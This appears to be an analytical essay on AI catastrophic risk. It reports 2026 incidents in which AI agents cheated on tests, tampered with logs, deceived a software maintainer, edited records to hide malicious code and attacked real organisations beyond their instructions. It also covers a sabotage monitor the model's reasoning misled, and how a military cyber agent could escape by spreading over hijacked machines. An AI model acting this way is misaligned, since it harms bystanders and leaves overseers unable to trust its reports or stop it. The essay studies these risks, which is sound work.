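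Evidence on the other steps comes mainly from incidents in 2026 in which AI agents attacked real organisations during tests of the agents' hacking skills.

The largest incident took place in July at OpenAI, whose agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what had happened for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt writes in a summary with the same title (2026) that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then worked together for days to get the scoring program to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

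OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and that 700 took part in the attack. They apparently attacked to learn how the scoring program worked. About 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so the record of the agents' actions is not fully reliable.

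A smaller incident followed later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 test runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The counts by model are very uneven:

- Anthropic's Mythos 5: 17 actions in 9 of 43 runs, or about one run in five.
- OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 2 actions in 1 of 35 runs.
- The other five models: none in 44 runs.

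Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence. That agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

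The conditions were unusual because AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters, allowed internet access, and not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible to solve legitimately. But in others, the agents had everything they needed to solve the task properly and still went beyond it.

Anthropic disclosed four more incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. In July the company thought the models had simply mistaken real targets for simulated ones. By September it had concluded that they tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real and were reckless in pursuing the task.

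Researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through the incident and changed the evidence in front of it. Clearer evidence that the targets were real made the model acknowledge possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

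### What the incidents show about goals

The incidents show that current agents can exceed their instructions for days at a time, deceive people and attack bystanders, all without being told to. This is fairly good evidence for part of the third step, because the agents sought resources and access as a means to something else, and an assigned task was enough to make them do so. Mythos 5, for example, looked for money to pay for a phone number, which it needed for an account that its task required.

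The evidence on whether AI agents resist correction is mixed. Tampering with logs and tidying up a suspicious record make it harder for people to intervene. But AISI found that no agent tried to break out of its test environment, and one of Anthropic's models stopped its attack when it realised the target was real. Its stopping may have been luck, since the model usually continued when researchers reran the same situation.

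None of the incidents shows a lasting goal, one that a system keeps across tasks and pursues even when the task gives it no reason to. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, and the agents at OpenAI and AISI were also trying to pass their tests. A lasting goal would be easier to see if agents with unrelated assignments kept working towards the same unrequested result, or carried on after their assignments ended.

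Supporters of the misalignment argument aren't reassured by the lack of evidence, because a system that was good at hiding a misaligned goal would look much like one that had none. This is a fair point, but it also weakens their case, because it means no amount of good behaviour could count as evidence against misalignment. Methods for examining what happens inside a model might eventually show whether it has such a goal. Anthropic used them on Mythos 5 and found only weak evidence that what the model wrote might not match its internal state.

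It also matters who assessed the models. Anthropic was judging its own, and when it published, METR's independent investigation of the four incidents had been agreed but not carried out. The Decoder reports that METR wants such investigations to establish whether agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether particular training caused the behaviour. Outside reviews have often been much narrower. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it redacted nothing.

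As for the fourth step, people stopped these agents easily once they noticed them. But noticing took days or months, which would have been long enough for a system that needed only a few days to get beyond reach. AISI ended its runs within an hour of an alert on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. One of Anthropic's incidents happened in January, and the company found it in August.

### From losing control to extinction

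Even if all four steps happened, people would have lost control of an AI system, which is not the same as dying out. RAND, an American research organisation, studied the remaining distance in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, explained the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

The team started from the hypothesis that AI could not conclusively threaten human extinction and looked for a scenario that would disprove it. They considered nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, because people are too numerous and widely spread. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would still leave about 800,000 people, far more than the species would need to recover. The team could not rule out extinction from a combination of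 diseases, or from very powerful greenhouse gases made on an industrial scale, but both would take a long and deliberate effort.

To cause human extinction, an AI system would need to have extinction as an objective, control the physical systems that do the killing, get people to help or at least not notice, and survive afterwards without anyone to maintain its machines. A drone attack or blackout, even a very large one, would not meet these conditions by itself.

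The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that campaigns on the subject, replied that a system which had already taken control would not need to hurry, since it could have billions of years to finish, and that it could order some people to kill others. The two positions are more compatible than they appear, because RAND's requirements would be hard to meet while people were still fighting the system and much easier once they no longer could. Most of the disagreement is about whether people would lose control so completely, which RAND's calculations don't address. Permanent loss of control would also count as existential in Grey and Segerie's sense, even if everyone lived.

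### Software that escapes and drones that run out of fuel

A single AI system could both attack infrastructure and escape human control without being a general intelligence. Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that states will build AI agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks on their own, and that such an agent could escape its makers' control.

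They expect these agents to target electricity, fuel and water, because threatening those services is a strong form of coercion. A small country without nuclear weapons might want an agent that retaliates automatically if the country's government falls. Fear of falling behind would push states to field such agents before testing them properly.

The makers of an agent built to attack would give it a harmful goal deliberately. This route therefore avoids the most doubtful step of the misalignment argument, in which an AI acquires such a goal by accident in training. For the harm to exceed what the makers intended, the agent would only have to continue after they wanted it to stop, or attack targets they hadn't chosen. The harm would begin as misuse and continue as malfunction or mild misalignment.

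Dubber and Lazar contrast their agent with a rogue drone, which needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance and so can do only limited damage before it stops. They compare the drone to an industrial accident. This is clearly right for a single weapon but less convincing for an arsenal. If a shared fault turned 10,000 weapons on the wrong people, they could kill about 1,750 people without refuelling, at the rate used earlier for small drones. If a malfunction started a war, the first drone's fuel would not limit the harm. Landmines need no fuel and go on killing people decades after the army that laid them has left. Still, a drone cannot make another drone, so the harm that faulty weapons can do directly is limited.

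Software, by contrast, can copy itself. Dubber and Lazar point to NotPetya and to WannaCry, another program that spread around the world in 2017. Both were only a few hundred kilobytes and could not adapt to what they found.

The largest AI models take up about a terabyte, roughly a million times as much as those programs, and need specialised chips to run. Copying a terabyte over an ordinary 100-megabit connection takes about 22 hours. But as Dubber and Lazar point out, intruders have stolen hundreds of gigabytes from large companies without anyone noticing in time, so size alone would not prevent a model from escaping.

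Running the copy is harder than making it. Dubber and Lazar suggest that an agent could spread parts of itself over many hijacked machines, so that no single seizure would stop it. Suppose a model is split among 20 computers in different places, and data takes 50 milliseconds to travel from one to the next. The model then needs at least a second to produce each word or piece of a word, and nearly three hours to produce a plan with 10,000 of them. In a data centre the same plan might take a few minutes. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge such delays but regard them as an engineering problem that a rich state could solve within a few years.

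Software that can copy itself still needs electricity and scarce chips, and their owners may notice the extra expense. This makes it much less different from a drone than its ability to copy itself suggests. Unlike a drone, though, it can look for new supplies itself, and defenders could never be sure they had found every copy. A smaller model would be easier to hide and run, but also less capable.

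An escaped agent would then face the same obstacles as any other intruder, including safety systems and staff who can run a plant by hand. Dubber and Lazar use the definition of catastrophe from the jurist Richard Posner, who places the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed 230,000 people, at its lower end. To kill that many people at the death rate of New York's 2003 blackout, an agent would have to keep 100 million people without power for 7 to 14 months. The death rate would surely rise during such a long blackout, so a shorter one might be enough, but the paper doesn't show how an agent would keep the power off for even a few weeks.

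In 2025, there was no public evidence that any state had deployed such an agent, and one analysis from that year considered the agent's ability to decide what to do inside a target its weakest part. That ability has since improved. A model has now completed AISI's simulated attack on a power plant, although on a network with no defenders.

### An attack without a known attacker

A government under attack might not know which of these dangers it was facing. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes "Robot Insurgency", an exercise RAND used to test how officials would respond. RAND ran it four times with different players. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials, played members of the US National Security Council in a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future.

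In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, power and water has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide. The agents' motive is unknown.

The players' choices depended heavily on who they thought was responsible. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A country can't move against China and work with it at the same time, so a wrong guess could turn an attack by software into a war between nuclear powers, which would probably kill far more people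 than the attack itself.

The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested protecting infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing ways to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Many thought the agents in the second half had already spread too far for the United States to do much against them.

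A game like this can't show how likely a rogue AI is, because the designers wrote one into the script. It is more useful as evidence about the officials. Identifying the attacker would be hard in reality too. People disputed who was behind the Polish and Minnesota attacks, even though they suspected only humans.

### Which danger deserves priority

Some people think present weapons and attacks should take priority over misalignment. Drones already kill civilians every week, intruders reach water controllers, and people who want to help can measure whether their efforts work. Dubber and Lazar criticise much writing on misalignment for showing only that a catastrophe is conceivable, without explaining how a system would turn its aims into damage or what anyone should do now.

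The case for focusing on present dangers is stronger without the argument that AI has stopped improving, because people need protection from drones however fast AI improves. A 2025 article from Brookings, a Washington think tank, claimed that language models no longer showed the rapid gains of 2022 and 2023, but METR's findings and the cyber tests of 2026 contradict that.

Others put misalignment first because it could end in extinction. An expert quoted by Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, calls this "an overriding priority" and considers other resilience efforts meaningless if humanity dies out.

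The arithmetic behind this view is simple. Suppose, for illustration, that weapons and attacks have a 20 percent chance of killing a million people, and misaligned AI a 1 percent chance of killing all 8.3 billion:

- Weapons and attacks: 0.20 × 1,000,000 = 200,000 expected deaths.
- Misaligned AI: 0.01 × 8,300,000,000 = 83 million expected deaths.

The two risks would have equal expected deaths only if the chance of extinction were as low as 0.0024 percent, even without counting future generations. But priorities also depend on how much a given amount of money would reduce each risk. If the same money could either halve the first risk or reduce the extinction risk by one part in a thousand, it would prevent 100,000 expected deaths in the first case and 83,000 in the second. Nobody knows how much the money would actually reduce the extinction risk, and people who argue for prioritizing that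 risk because of its size often leave this out.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing other people's reasons. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, first if governments and companies carried on as before and then if they took practical, cost-effective precautions.

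| Risk | As before | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |

More experts (27 percent) also named weapons and cyberattacks among their top three concerns than any other risk. At first sight, this supports people who prioritize present dangers.

It supports them less than it seems to. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, among other criteria, and a blackout could cost that much while killing a few thousand. The weapons category also included biological and nuclear weapons. "Catastrophic" was the highest level on the scale and covered both a million deaths and the end of humanity, so it can't test the argument from extinction.

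The percentages are probably too high. The experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5 percent chance of catastrophe within five years, even with precautions, which is hard to believe for such a varied list. Saeri and colleagues present the numbers as expert beliefs, not calibrated forecasts. The ranking seems more trustworthy than the percentages, although the gap between the two risks in the table is small.

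People on the first side often complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms, or its benefits. Reading about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout. This is good evidence that the public can worry about both, but not that a ministry with one AI budget or a laboratory with a limited number of researchers can work on both equally.

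A third position is that the division is misleading because the same safeguards work against both kinds of risk. Saeri and colleagues point out that one model can enable many kinds of harm, so measures applied to the model can reduce several risks together. For example, Anthropic ships a public model, Claude Fable 5, with filters to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. It found that these filters would have blocked its three main 2026 incidents, in which no person had intended to attack a real target. Likewise, a maintainer who refuses suspicious code doesn't need to know whether a criminal or an AI agent wrote it, and a pump that staff can run by hand keeps working after either kind of attack.

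This seems right about much of the practical work, and it makes the dispute over priorities less urgent than it sounds. But the overlap is partial. Anthropic also tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Fixing that problem takes research that doesn't make a waterworks any safer.

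Solving alignment would not close these routes, because a perfectly aligned system would still do what its owner intended, and some owners would intend to kill people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues against the common view that everything depends on alignment, and lists drone swarms and seizures of power by people among the dangers that would remain.
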